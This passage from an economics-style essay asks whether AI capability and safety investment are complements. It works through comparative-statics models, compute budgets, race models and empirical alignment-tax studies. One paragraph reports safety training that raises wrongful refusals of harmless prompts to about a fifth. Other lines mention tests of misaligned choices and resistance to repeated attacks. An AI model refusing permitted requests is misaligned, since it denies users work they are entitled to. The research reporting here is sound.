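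To see the consequences, let the terms of A's payoff that affect its responses be

−½(k_A² + s_A²) − 0.5k_A s_A + 0.2k_A k_B + γs_A k_B,

and let B's be the same with A and B exchanged. The table shows how the equilibrium changes per unit of subsidy paid to A alone for safety.

| γ | k_A | s_A | k_B | s_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.79 | +1.46 | −0.32 | +0.32 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | +1.32 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
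| 0.6 | −0.68 | +1.39 | +0.09 | −0.45 |

The second and third rows have the same signs for every cross effect, but B's capability investment falls in one and rises in the other. When A cuts capability investment, B has less reason to invest in either capability or safety. B's lower safety investment then makes capability more attractive to it. With γ at 0.6, this second effect is stronger than the first, so a subsidy meant to make A safer raises B's capability investment and greatly reduces its safety investment.

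An analyst could look for an order more elaborate than a reversal. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, points out that the analyst chooses the order, since it is not part of a game's description. He proves that any game with at least two pure-strategy equilibria has an order in which best responses rise. The construction puts one equilibrium at the bottom and another at the top, and leaves all other outcomes unranked against each other. Such an order gives almost no guidance on policy, because moving up in it need not mean more safety investment or less capability investment.

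## Fixed budgets of compute

Topkis's theorem may not apply when a developer has a fixed supply of computing power, even if capability and safety investment are complements. The theorem requires both a supermodular payoff and a set of options that forms a lattice. Suppose a developer has 10 units of computing power, so that capability investment k and safety investment s can add up to at most 10. It can choose (8, 2) or (2, 8), but their join, (8, 8), would take 16 units. The options therefore don't form a lattice, and the theorem doesn't apply to this developer, whatever its payoff.

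### A subsidy under a binding budget

When a developer uses its whole budget both before and after a policy change, capability investment can rise only if safety investment falls by the same amount, and vice versa. A safety subsidy never lowers safety investment, whatever the developer's options, so in this case it cannot raise capability investment.

For example, let the marginal return to capability investment be 8 − 4k + 2s and the marginal return to safety investment be 8 − 4s + 2k + t, where t is the subsidy. Each unit of one investment raises the marginal return to the other by 2, so the investments are complements. The table shows what the developer chooses with unlimited computing power and with 10 units.

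| Subsidy, t | k, no limit | s, no limit | k, 10 units | s, 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 24 | 8.00 | 12.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |

Until the subsidy reaches 4, the developer has spare computing power, and investment in both capability and safety rises. After that, the developer uses its whole compute budget, and each further unit of subsidy moves 1/12 of a unit of investment from capability to safety. At a subsidy of 12, capability investment has returned to its initial level.

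Complementarity still affects the size of the shift. If u(k, s) is the payoff without the subsidy, then along a binding budget

ds/dt = 1/(2u_ks − u_kk − u_ss),

provided the denominator is positive. With u_kk and u_ss both at −4, safety investment rises by 1/12 per unit of subsidy when the cross effect is 2, and by 1/4 when it is −2. Without a budget it would rise by 1/3 in both cases. Complements respond less because cutting capability makes safety work less valuable, while the extra safety work makes the lost capability more valuable.

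Once the budget binds, only the difference between the payments per unit of capability and safety investment affects how the developer divides its computing power. Equal payments have no effect on the division because the developer collects the same total whichever one it chooses.

Measuring capability investment downwards turns the options into a lattice. In this reversed order, the join of two choices combines the smaller k with the larger s, so it never uses more compute than the choice that had the larger s. The meet stays within the budget for the same reason. When the investments are substitutes, the budget causes no difficulty because the reversed order works for both the payoff and the options. When they are complements, the payoff requires k to be measured upwards, which conflicts with the order required by the budget. This conflict disappears if the developer always uses all its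 compute, because its options are then fully ranked in the reversed order and the payoff automatically satisfies the theorem's condition. The theorem then gives the same answer as the arithmetic, which is more safety and less capability.

### Quah's theorem for larger budgets

A developer that acquires more chips can raise both investments, but the standard theorem doesn't show that it will. The theorem requires the new set of options to be higher than the old one in the strong set order, and it isn't when the budget grows from 10 to 12 units. The old set contains (8, 2) and the new one contains (2, 10), but their join, (8, 10), takes 18 units, which exceeds the new budget. Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a consumer with a higher income buys more of every good.

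The remedy of Quah, in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, is to compare choices at the corners of a parallelogram instead of a rectangle. Let x′ be an option in the old set and y an option in the new set, with more capability investment in x′ than in y. Let v be the extra safety investment in y, if any. The new set ranks higher for capability, in what Quah calls the generalized strong set order, if for every such pair there is a number λ from 0 to 1 such that

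x′ ∧ y + λv is in the old set, and x′ ∨ y − λv is in the new set.

Consider the allocations (8, 2) and (2, 10), where the first number is units of compute for capability and the second is units for safety. They use 10 and 12 units in total, and v is 8 units of safety. Setting λ = 0.75 gives (2, 8) and (8, 4), which also use 10 and 12 units.

Weakening the condition on the options means strengthening the one on the payoff. To show that capability investment never falls as the budget grows, we need a supermodular payoff and returns to safety that never increase at any fixed level of capability. In the example, these two assumptions give

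Π(8, 4) − Π(8, 2) ≥ Π(2, 10) − Π(2, 8).

Both sides measure the value of two more units of safety. These units are worth more on the left because the developer there has less safety, which has diminishing returns, and more capability, which complements safety. So if (8, 2) was at least as good as (2, 8) under the old budget, (8, 4) is at least as good as (2, 10) under the new one. A developer with more computing power therefore has no reason to switch to less capability. The prediction for safety investment also requires that capability never has increasing returns.

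The assumption about returns is essential. Suppose the payoff is 5k + s², so the cross effect is zero and the payoff is supermodular, but each unit of safety is worth more than the last. With 4 units of computing power, the developer puts everything into capability and earns 20, more than the 16 it would earn from safety. With 6 units, it would earn 30 from capability and 36 from safety, so it switches entirely to safety. Capability investment falls from 4 to 0 because the budget grew. Something like this could happen if a safety programme achieved little below a minimum size.

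Quah's assumptions allow economies of scale. For example, the payoff ks satisfies them, even though doubling both investments quadruples it. The theorem also covers budgets in which each extra unit of an input uses more of the budget than the last. Its condition is sufficient, but it is necessary only if the prediction must hold for every pair of option sets ranked in this way. For a particular budget, both investments may rise even if the condition fails.

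Calculus shows how much weaker the requirement can be. If B is the budget and it binds, then

dk/dB = (u_ks − u_ss)/(2u_ks − u_kk − u_ss).

When u_kk and u_ss are both −4, each extra unit of compute raises both investments by half a unit, whether the cross effect is 2 or −2. Diminishing returns alone can lead a developer to spread extra compute over both kinds of work. So a developer expanding capability and safety research together as its compute budget grows is not evidence that the two are complements.

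### Resources and the number of competitors

A race gives each developer further reasons to move resources between capability and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

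If a fixed industry total of compute is divided among more firms, they put more of it into speed. This raises both total speed and the conditional risk, which is the chance that AGI brings doom once it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

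Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on conditional risk depends on the number of firms. The risk rises if there are more firms than the critical number, but it can fall if there are fewer, because the extra resources let them pursue safety alongside capability.

A small example shows how timing can produce this pattern. Each firm puts a fraction *a* of its resources into speed, and its chance of succeeding in any year is proportional to the resources it puts into speed. If it succeeds first, its system causes a disaster with probability *a*. The winner gains 10 if there is no disaster, and every firm, including the winner, loses 10 if there is one. Firms discount the future. At first, a firm that put everything into speed would succeed at a yearly rate equal to its discount rate. Then every firm's resources double.

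| Firms | Average payoff per firm when AGI arrives | Chance of disaster, initial resources | Chance of disaster, doubled resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 23.9% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | −1.2 | 26.7% | 27.3% |

The payoffs in the table are for the initial resources. A firm that speeds up brings AGI closer, whoever wins. With two firms, AGI's arrival is good for them on average, so impatience gives them a reason to hurry. Doubling their resources shortens the wait, so impatience matters less and they shift towards safety. With five firms, arrival is bad for them on average, so wanting to postpone it gives them a reason to be cautious. Doubling their resources weakens that reason by shortening the wait, and they shift towards speed.

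Restricting resources would have the opposite effects, so in the two-firm race it would raise the conditional risk. A restriction could still be worthwhile, because conditional risk doesn't include the benefit of additional time before AGI arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each improve welfare in some circumstances. For instance, a firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too.

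### Taking computing power from customers

A laboratory that also uses its computing power to serve customers can do more safety work without taking computing power from capability research. Gan models a single laboratory and asks whether the computing power for safety should come from capability research or from serving customers. A regulator sets the shares for capability research, safety research and customers, which again start at 50, 5 and 45 percent. The laboratory has no payoff of its own, so the model addresses what the regulator should require and doesn't predict how a developer would respond to a subsidy.

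The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. Total computing power doubles every six months. Capability advances with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, and more capable AI also speeds up the research. Halving the share of computing power for capability research delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Half of what the laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share devoted to safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning about safety by about a fifth.

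Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at the starting shares. The regulator minimizes this chance but may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or reduce customers' service by more than a set amount. In the main case, that amount is 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months.

If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers' share, capability is not delayed. With constant shares, the regulator can raise the safety share to 14.8 percent and leave customers with 35.2 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57.7 percent.

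Taking computing power from capability research also lowers risk because the laboratory has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but raises risk because the laboratory spends longer at each dangerous level. In the baseline the extra learning matters more, so a percentage point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline, taking the point from customers would remove more hazard.

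Customers still lose when capability research gives up the computing power, because better models reach them later, and so does the computing power that becomes free when capability research ends. How much they lose from the second delay depends on how much of that computing power could serve them. The table shows Gan's figures for the allocation with 14.8 percent for safety. Hazard measures accumulated danger, and services are in index units.

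| Source of computing power | Hazard removed per unit of share | Services lost per unit of share | Hazard removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if all the freed computing power can serve customers | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if none of it can | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources when customers can use 63.5 percent of all computing power after capability research ends. Above that share, customers are the better source, and below it capability research is. If customers could never use more than their original 45 percent, the best constant shares would be 40.7 percent for capability research, 14.3 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54.8 percent.

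The threshold is sensitive to several assumptions:

- **The starting share of capability research.** With a larger share, losing one percentage point is a smaller proportional cut and causes less delay. The threshold is 97.4 percent if capability research starts with 65 percent of computing power and 46.6 percent if it starts with 35 percent.
- **The value of services.** If the value of services grows with the fourth root of their quantity instead of the square root, customers lose much more from each successive cut, and capability research is the cheaper source however much customers can use. With a power of three-quarters, the threshold falls to 42.9 percent.
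- **The limit on lost services.** A higher limit allows the regulator to take more from customers, and each unit costs them more than the last. At a limit of 34.5 percent, capability research is again always the cheaper source at the margin.

The length of the period hardly matters. The threshold stays close to 60 percent whether the period lasts 9, 18 or 36 months.

Varying the share of computing power used for safety research over time can help more than changing where that computing power comes from. If the regulator sets the share above a third at first and then lowers it in steps, taking all the computing power from customer services, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51.0 percent. Starting high helps because early safety knowledge protects against nearly all the later danger, and because early computing power is worth less to customers, since models are weaker and there is less computing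 power overall. Under the same limit on lost services, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance by at most another 0.9 percentage points.

### How laboratories divide their computing power

Gan compares these results with figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for a planned sale of shares. Anthropic has a single pool of computing power and assesses it as a whole rather than by workload. The pool isn't perfectly flexible, and the company warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

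Anthropic buys most of its computing power well in advance through multi-year commitments, so treating the total as fixed is a reasonable approximation over a few months but not over a year. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025. With growth this fast, a safety subsidy might only slow the expansion of capability research, even if it takes computing power from that research at any given moment.

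Serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and its revenue was $16.286 billion. If the 27 percent applies to the whole expense, Anthropic spent at most about $2.4 billion on computing power to serve paying customers.

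The remaining 73 percent or more paid for research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. These shares are of dollars spent, not chips used, and they include some safety work.

In Gan's model, once capability research's share exceeds about 64 percent, taking compute from it always sacrifices less than taking it from elsewhere. The 73 percent figure is above that level, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the compute for extra safety work from capability research. This conclusion is uncertain because the 73 percent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so capability research alone could be below 64 percent.

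Anthropic might choose differently if the decision were its own. It calls itself "first and foremost a research lab", although it has had more demand than it could serve. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of computing power used for research more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers. A lab with those priorities could meet a new safety requirement by serving fewer customers, without cutting its capability research.

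### Fixed shares and capability spillovers

A regulator may have to set the shares before it knows how well safety research works or whether it also advances capability. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from growth in total computing power, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. Three include the capability spillover of 0.2 units per unit of safety research.

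The regulator chooses one set of constant shares that stays within both limits in all 13 cases. Gan measures the regret of this choice, which is the chance of catastrophe under these shares minus the lowest chance the regulator could have achieved with constant shares if it had known which case it faced.

In the ten cases without a spillover, regret is at most 0.28 percentage points with the baseline settings and at most 1.13 points across 12 variants with different settings. In the spillover cases, regret is 7.2 to 10.7 points across the same variants.

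The difference arises because a spillover changes how much service customers lose under a given rule. Without one, the regulator knows in advance how much they will lose under any set of shares, and the same shares do nearly as well as possible in every case. With a spillover, safety research brings better models to customers sooner, so they lose less than the limit allows. A regulator who knew this would increase the share for safety research until the loss reached the limit. One who doesn't know has to choose shares that would keep the loss within the limit even without the spillover.

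Most of this regret comes from a missed opportunity to reduce risk. Under the main limit on lost services, and if customers can use all the freed computing power, the fixed shares leave a 58.1 percent chance of catastrophe without a spillover and 58.7 percent with one. The same safety programme is only slightly riskier when it also speeds up capability, but a regulator who knew about the spillover could have lowered that chance to 53.2 percent. In this setting, finding out whether a spillover exists would reduce the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unusually weak would not reduce it.

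## What the evidence on alignment and capability shows

Safety training sometimes makes a model less capable and sometimes more capable, and methods published in 2026 avoid much of the loss. This evidence doesn't show whether capability and safety investment are complements, because nearly all of it comes from comparing one model before and after safety training. The cross effect depends on how the result of that comparison changes as a developer invests more in capability. A few studies report enough data to estimate part of the cross effect. Some estimates are positive and others are negative.

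### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF is the best-known case of alignment work that may have sped up AI. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, a researcher who had led some of OpenAI's early RLHF work defended it against the charge that it hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI more profitable. The researcher guessed that their work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. They argued that companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. They also argued that doing the work early let alignment researchers move on to harder problems.

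A critic replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability. The critic credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Almost no lab focused on capability had built an RLHF system by then, so the critic doubted that others would soon have done the same work.

The researcher gave more weight to ChatGPT's free and simple chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model. OpenAI had already released two similar models, one tuned by imitation and the other by RLHF, and the differences between them seemed modest. The critic answered that commercial success depends less on average quality than on avoiding bad answers. Microsoft's Bing chatbot apparently lacked RLHF and behaved erratically in public, but the researcher replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

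The two estimates were closer than they looked. The critic was measuring $10 billion against worldwide AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes it 2 to 5 percent of the total, and the researcher found that plausible. They still disagreed about how long withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI. The researcher thought 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic thought 8 to 16.

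Neither estimate isolates a cross effect. The researcher's figure of a few tenths of a percent is mainly an estimate of the capability spillover. The critic's $10 billion figure is for capability investment, which is closer to what the theorem requires, because if models earn more once they behave well, alignment work raises the return to building stronger ones. But that figure combines the effects of RLHF, the chat interface, and the race between Google and Microsoft, and the race reflects strategic complementarity between companies rather than within one.

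Experiments by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI show that RLHF can replace a lot of capability investment, since contractors preferred a small RLHF model to a far larger GPT-3. Adding a few examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt helped, but contractors still preferred the largest RLHF model 71 percent of the time.

A developer may be able to substitute safety for capability even when investing in one raises the return to the other. If the value of a model's answers were its capability multiplied by its safety, for example, halving capability and doubling safety would leave that value unchanged, yet each unit of safety would raise the return to capability. Ouyang and colleagues compared models of three sizes, each with and without RLHF, so their results cover both small and large models, tuned and untuned. However, they reported win rates, which can't exceed 100 percent and don't measure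 what customers would pay.

### Measured alignment taxes

The largest measured losses of capability from safety training come from reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with brief refusals. The model almost stopped giving harmful answers, but its average accuracy on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. That is below the 40.8 percent scored by the ordinary chat model it was built on, which had no reasoning training. The safety training took about ten minutes on eight chips, so the lost capability was nearly its only downside.

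Training on a second dataset, SafeChain, teaches the model to reason at length before refusing. This reduced the model's accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of harmful questions.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace much of the loss to training examples written by people or other models, which pull a model away from its own way of reasoning. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. For the brief refusals, this removed about three-quarters of the loss but lowered safety by 3 points. For another dataset, STAR-1, it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost.

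How a model learns from the examples matters too. A model's first few words mostly determine whether it refuses, but ordinary training makes it copy the whole example. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPSA, a method in which the model writes its own answers instead. A frozen copy of the model, with safety instructions in its prompt, scores each word by how likely the copy would have been to write it. The two copies' probabilities differ mainly on the early words, so training mainly changes those. Across five models, OPSA left reasoning scores 3 points higher on average than ThinkSafe, which trains a model on fixed answers it wrote earlier.

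Other methods alter the training updates directly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* estimates which changes to a model's parameters would affect its general abilities, and removes those changes from each safety update. In one comparison, this raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so a developer can accept longer training in exchange for losing less capability. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes only the part of a safety update that conflicts with reasoning, and also mixes maths, coding and other reasoning problems into the training.

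Developers can also start alignment work during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. They asked the model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. The model's average score on seven capability tests was 4 points lower than without the documents, or 2 points lower when the team added them only near the end of training. The team did not repeat the runs, so some of that difference may be chance.

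| Study | Model and safety training | Safety result | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, brief refusals | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.4 → 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, SafeChain | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.4 → 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, brief refusals | Safe answers: 38.3% → 99.5% | 57.8 → 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, the same refusals in its own words | Safe answers: 38.3% → 96.3% | 57.8 → 48.7 |
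| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* | Llama3.1-8B, ordinary preference training | Refusal score: 56.6 → 97.7 | 67.3 → 41.2 (following instructions) |
| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* | Llama3.1-8B, the same with altered updates | Refusal score: 56.6 → 85.9 | 67.3 → 63.8 (following instructions) |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, added documents | Misaligned choices: 34% → 9% | 49 → 45 |
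| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SAVeR² | Safety score: 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, OPSA | Harmful answers: 27.3% → 1.9% | 84.0 → 86.6 |

### Negative taxes

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training inevitably causes. The last row of the table is a counterexample, since Qwen3-8B scored 2.5 points higher after safety training.

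The whole gain came from two coding tests. The model's score on one of them, HumanEval, rose from 82.9 to 93.3, while its scores on three maths and science tests fell by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Training the same model on SafeChain raised its HumanEval score almost as much, to 92.7, but made it more likely to give harmful answers. The improvement in coding may therefore have little to do with the model becoming safer.

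Sun and colleagues also report small gains of about 1.5 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.5 points for one with 14 billion. Their training includes practice in maths and coding, which is capability investment by most definitions. Without this practice, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 rather than 93.1 on a maths test and 30.1 rather than 33.7 on a coding test. Attributing the whole result to safety work would therefore overstate the spillover.

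Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Reasoning tests don't measure this, so customers may find a model less useful even when its benchmark scores haven't fallen. OPSA raised the reasoning score of Qwen3-1.7B by 0.6 points, but the share of harmless prompts the model refused in one test rose from zero to 21 percent. In Sun and colleagues' tests, wrongful refusals rose from 4.7 to 22.3 percent, even with extra training to prevent them.

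### Safety scores that track capability

Some safety tests largely measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 26 chat models' results on 12 capability tests into a single capability score for each model, using the weighting that made this score vary most between models. It then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

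The correlation with capability was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between two anonymous models. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so these two alignment tests tracked capability about as well as an ordinary capability test does. Both tests give higher scores to answers that people like, and people like competent answers, so a developer could raise its "alignment" score just by training a larger model.

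The relationship is less clear for resistance to misuse. *EvalSafetyGap* compiled public figures for ten recent models and compared their capability with their resistance to repeated attacks of up to 100 attempts. Capability scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.92, while resistance scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.52. With so few models, and with 13 of the 70 underlying figures estimated, the correlation could be positive, negative or zero.

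*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. These findings can both be true because Huang and colleagues tested a model that had received no safety training after its reasoning training, while finished models reflect all of their developers' work, including work on safety.

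For the same reason, and because richer developers can buy more of both investments, a correlation across finished models can't reveal the cross effect.

### Taxes at different levels of capability

With two levels of each investment, the cross effect on capability is the gain from capability investment when the model has safety training, minus the gain when it doesn't. This equals the alignment tax (the capability lost to safety training) on the weaker model minus the tax on the stronger one, so a tax that shrinks as models improve counts towards complementarity.

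Fu and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They applied three kinds of safety training, based on the same set of prompts, to models of several sizes. If we treat a larger model as more capability investment, their average reasoning scores give these cross effects:

| Models compared | Safety training | Gain from larger model, without safety training | Gain with safety training | Cross effect on score |
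|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 8B | SafeChain | 32.3 | 45.2 | +12.9 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 8B | ThinkSafe | 32.3 | 39.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 8B | OPSA | 32.3 | 38.6 | +6.3 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5B and 8B | SafeChain | 11.8 | 9.7 | −2.1 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5B and 8B | ThinkSafe | 11.8 | 13.5 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5B and 8B | OPSA | 11.8 | 10.8 | −1.0 |

The cross effects are all positive for Qwen3, because the small model loses more than the large one. For R1-Distill they are small and mixed.

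OPSA lowers the score of the smallest Qwen3 model from 51.7 to 48.0 and raises the score of the largest from 84.0 to 86.6. For any developer that prefers higher scores, this makes the weaker model less valuable and the stronger one more valuable, so it increases the return to building the stronger one. This conclusion holds however much each point is worth to the developer, which test scores usually don't show.

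Sun and colleagues' safety training raised the average score at 1.5 billion parameters, lowered it at 7 billion and raised it at 14 billion. By the same argument, the investments are substitutes between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and complements between 7 and 14 billion. But the loss at 7 billion was only 0.7 points, and one more correct answer on a 30-question maths contest included in the average would have almost erased it.

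The loss in capability also depends on the training method. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, training Qwen2.5 models to imitate safe answers lowered their instruction-following scores by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, lowered them by 6.5, 2.2 and 1.1 points at the same sizes. The loss shrank with each increase in model size under preference training, but not under imitation training.

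Different tests can also give cross effects of opposite sign for the same models. Huang et al. and Xie et al. used the same kind of brief refusals on s1.1 models with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters. On a maths test, the larger model lost 42.8 points and the smaller one 71.2, a cross effect of +28.4. On a graduate-level science test, the larger model lost 23.2 points and the smaller one 14.1, a cross effect of −9.1. But the smaller model's science score had fallen to 25.8 percent, and guessing would give about 25 percent, so it could hardly have fallen further. The comparison is also rough because the two teams tested their models separately.

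The developer's payoff depends on preventing harm as well as on capability. In Huang and colleagues' results, safety training on brief refusals cut the reasoning model's rate of harmful answers by 59.6 percentage points. The underlying chat model's rate was only 16.7 percent, so safety training could have cut it by at most 16.7 points. Safety training therefore reduced the rate by at least 42.9 points more after reasoning training than it could have before. If harmful answers cost the developer money, the two kinds of training are complements in this part of the payoff.

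Making a model larger can reduce the number of harmful answers that safety training prevents. Before safety training, the largest Qwen3 model gave harmful answers less often than the smallest. Training with OPSA then lowered the rate of harmful answers by 50.5 percentage points in the smallest model and 25.4 in the largest. The training would still prevent more harm in the largest model if each of its harmful answers did at least twice as much damage, which is possible for a more capable model with more users.

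### Capability as an input to safety work

More capable AI can make safety work cheaper. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to grade their model's answers during training. Tice and colleagues used six models to write nearly 15 million documents, and Claude Opus 4.5 to write the questions that measured misalignment. Paying people to do this work would have cost far more.

A model's own abilities can also help make it safer. In OPSA, the model is its own teacher, so it must already be able to behave safely when instructed to. Fu and colleagues tried different instructions, which changed the model's answers from unsafe to safe for between 9 and 78 percent of harmful requests. The more effective instructions produced safer models after training. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests, which suggests that it could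 already recognise them.

If capability investment lowers the cost of a unit of safety work, it contributes positively to the cross effect. For example, if a set of training examples costs 10 when people write it and 4 when a capable model does, a developer with such a model has reason to buy more sets. But a developer that can rent a good model gets the same savings without investing in capability itself. Sun et al. and Tice et al. both relied on models that other organisations had built. This source of complementarity is therefore strongest for a leading developer whose best model isn't available elsewhere.

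The same reasoning applies to AI systems that carry out alignment research themselves. A more capable system gets more alignment research out of each unit of computing power, but it may also get more capability research. If the two kinds of research compete for the same chips, a more capable system leads the developer to shift chips towards whichever kind it speeds up more.

### Testing for a cross effect

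A direct test would compare four models: one with neither extra investment, one with extra capability investment, one with extra safety investment and one with both. Huang and colleagues tested the chat model, the reasoning model and the reasoning model with safety training, but not the chat model with the same safety training.

Without safety training, reasoning training raised the average score by 22.6 points. For it to add as much with the brief refusals, the missing safety-trained chat model would have to score below about 10 percent. Guessing on the science test would give an average of 8.3 percent even with no points on the other tests, so the cross effect on scores is very probably negative. With SafeChain, that model would have to score below 33.7 percent, a loss of 7.1 points, so the cross effect could easily have either sign. Training the missing model would take about ten minutes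 on the chips that Huang and colleagues used.

Tice and colleagues report results for all four combinations, but of two kinds of safety work. Without the added documents, their model made misaligned choices 45 percent of the time. Later training, together with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, reduced this to 34 percent. With the documents, the rate was 9 percent both before and after these later steps. The paper calls the two kinds of work complementary, in the everyday sense that developers can use them together. But by this measure they are substitutes, because the later steps lowered the rate by 11 percentage points without the documents and did not lower it with them.

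To test whether capability and safety investments complement each other, a developer could start several training runs and assign extra computing power for capability to a random half. It would then assign extra safety work to a random half of each group and calculate the cross effect from the four groups' average payoffs.

Several details would determine whether the answer is useful:

- **Spending has to be equal.** The extra safety work should cost the same on the weaker and the stronger model. Fu and colleagues gave every model the same prompts but trained the largest on twice as many chips.
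- **The outcome has to be the developer's payoff.** That includes what customers would pay, the expected cost of harm and the date on which the developer could release each model. Safety work that clears a strong model for release could be very valuable even if it lowers the model's test scores.
- **The estimate needs many runs.** If each of the four averages has a standard error of 1 point, an alignment tax has a standard error of 1.4 points and the cross effect has one of 2. Most of the cross effects for R1-Distill would be too small to detect.
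- **Two levels may not be enough.** The sign can change as either investment grows, so the developer should choose levels close to those that a policy would produce.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for capability than for safety. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 chip-hours, while many of the safety methods need only a few hours on a few chips. A developer could save money by making several copies of one pretrained model and applying a different amount of safety work to each.

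Economists who study how firms are organised face a similar problem, since they can rarely assign a firm's practices at random. One of their tests compares the performance of firms that use both of two practices, only one, or neither. The result can be badly wrong if the firms also differ in other ways. Suppose capability investment always adds 3 to a developer's payoff and safety investment always adds 2, so the cross effect is zero. If the only developers that make both investments are also better managed, which adds another 4, their payoff is 9. An analyst who compares this with payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 for the others would calculate a cross effect of 4.

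The other test uses firms' choices. It needs an outside change that directly affects only one of the two investments, such as a safety grant that one country offers and another doesn't. If developers that become eligible for the grant increase their capability investment relative to the others, the investments are complements, and if they reduce it, the investments are substitutes. This test doesn't require measuring the payoff, but there are only a few leading developers to compare. The analyst also has to wait until developers can buy more computing power, because with a fixed supply, extra safety work can crowd out capability research even when the two are complements.

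## Safety subsidies and safety standards

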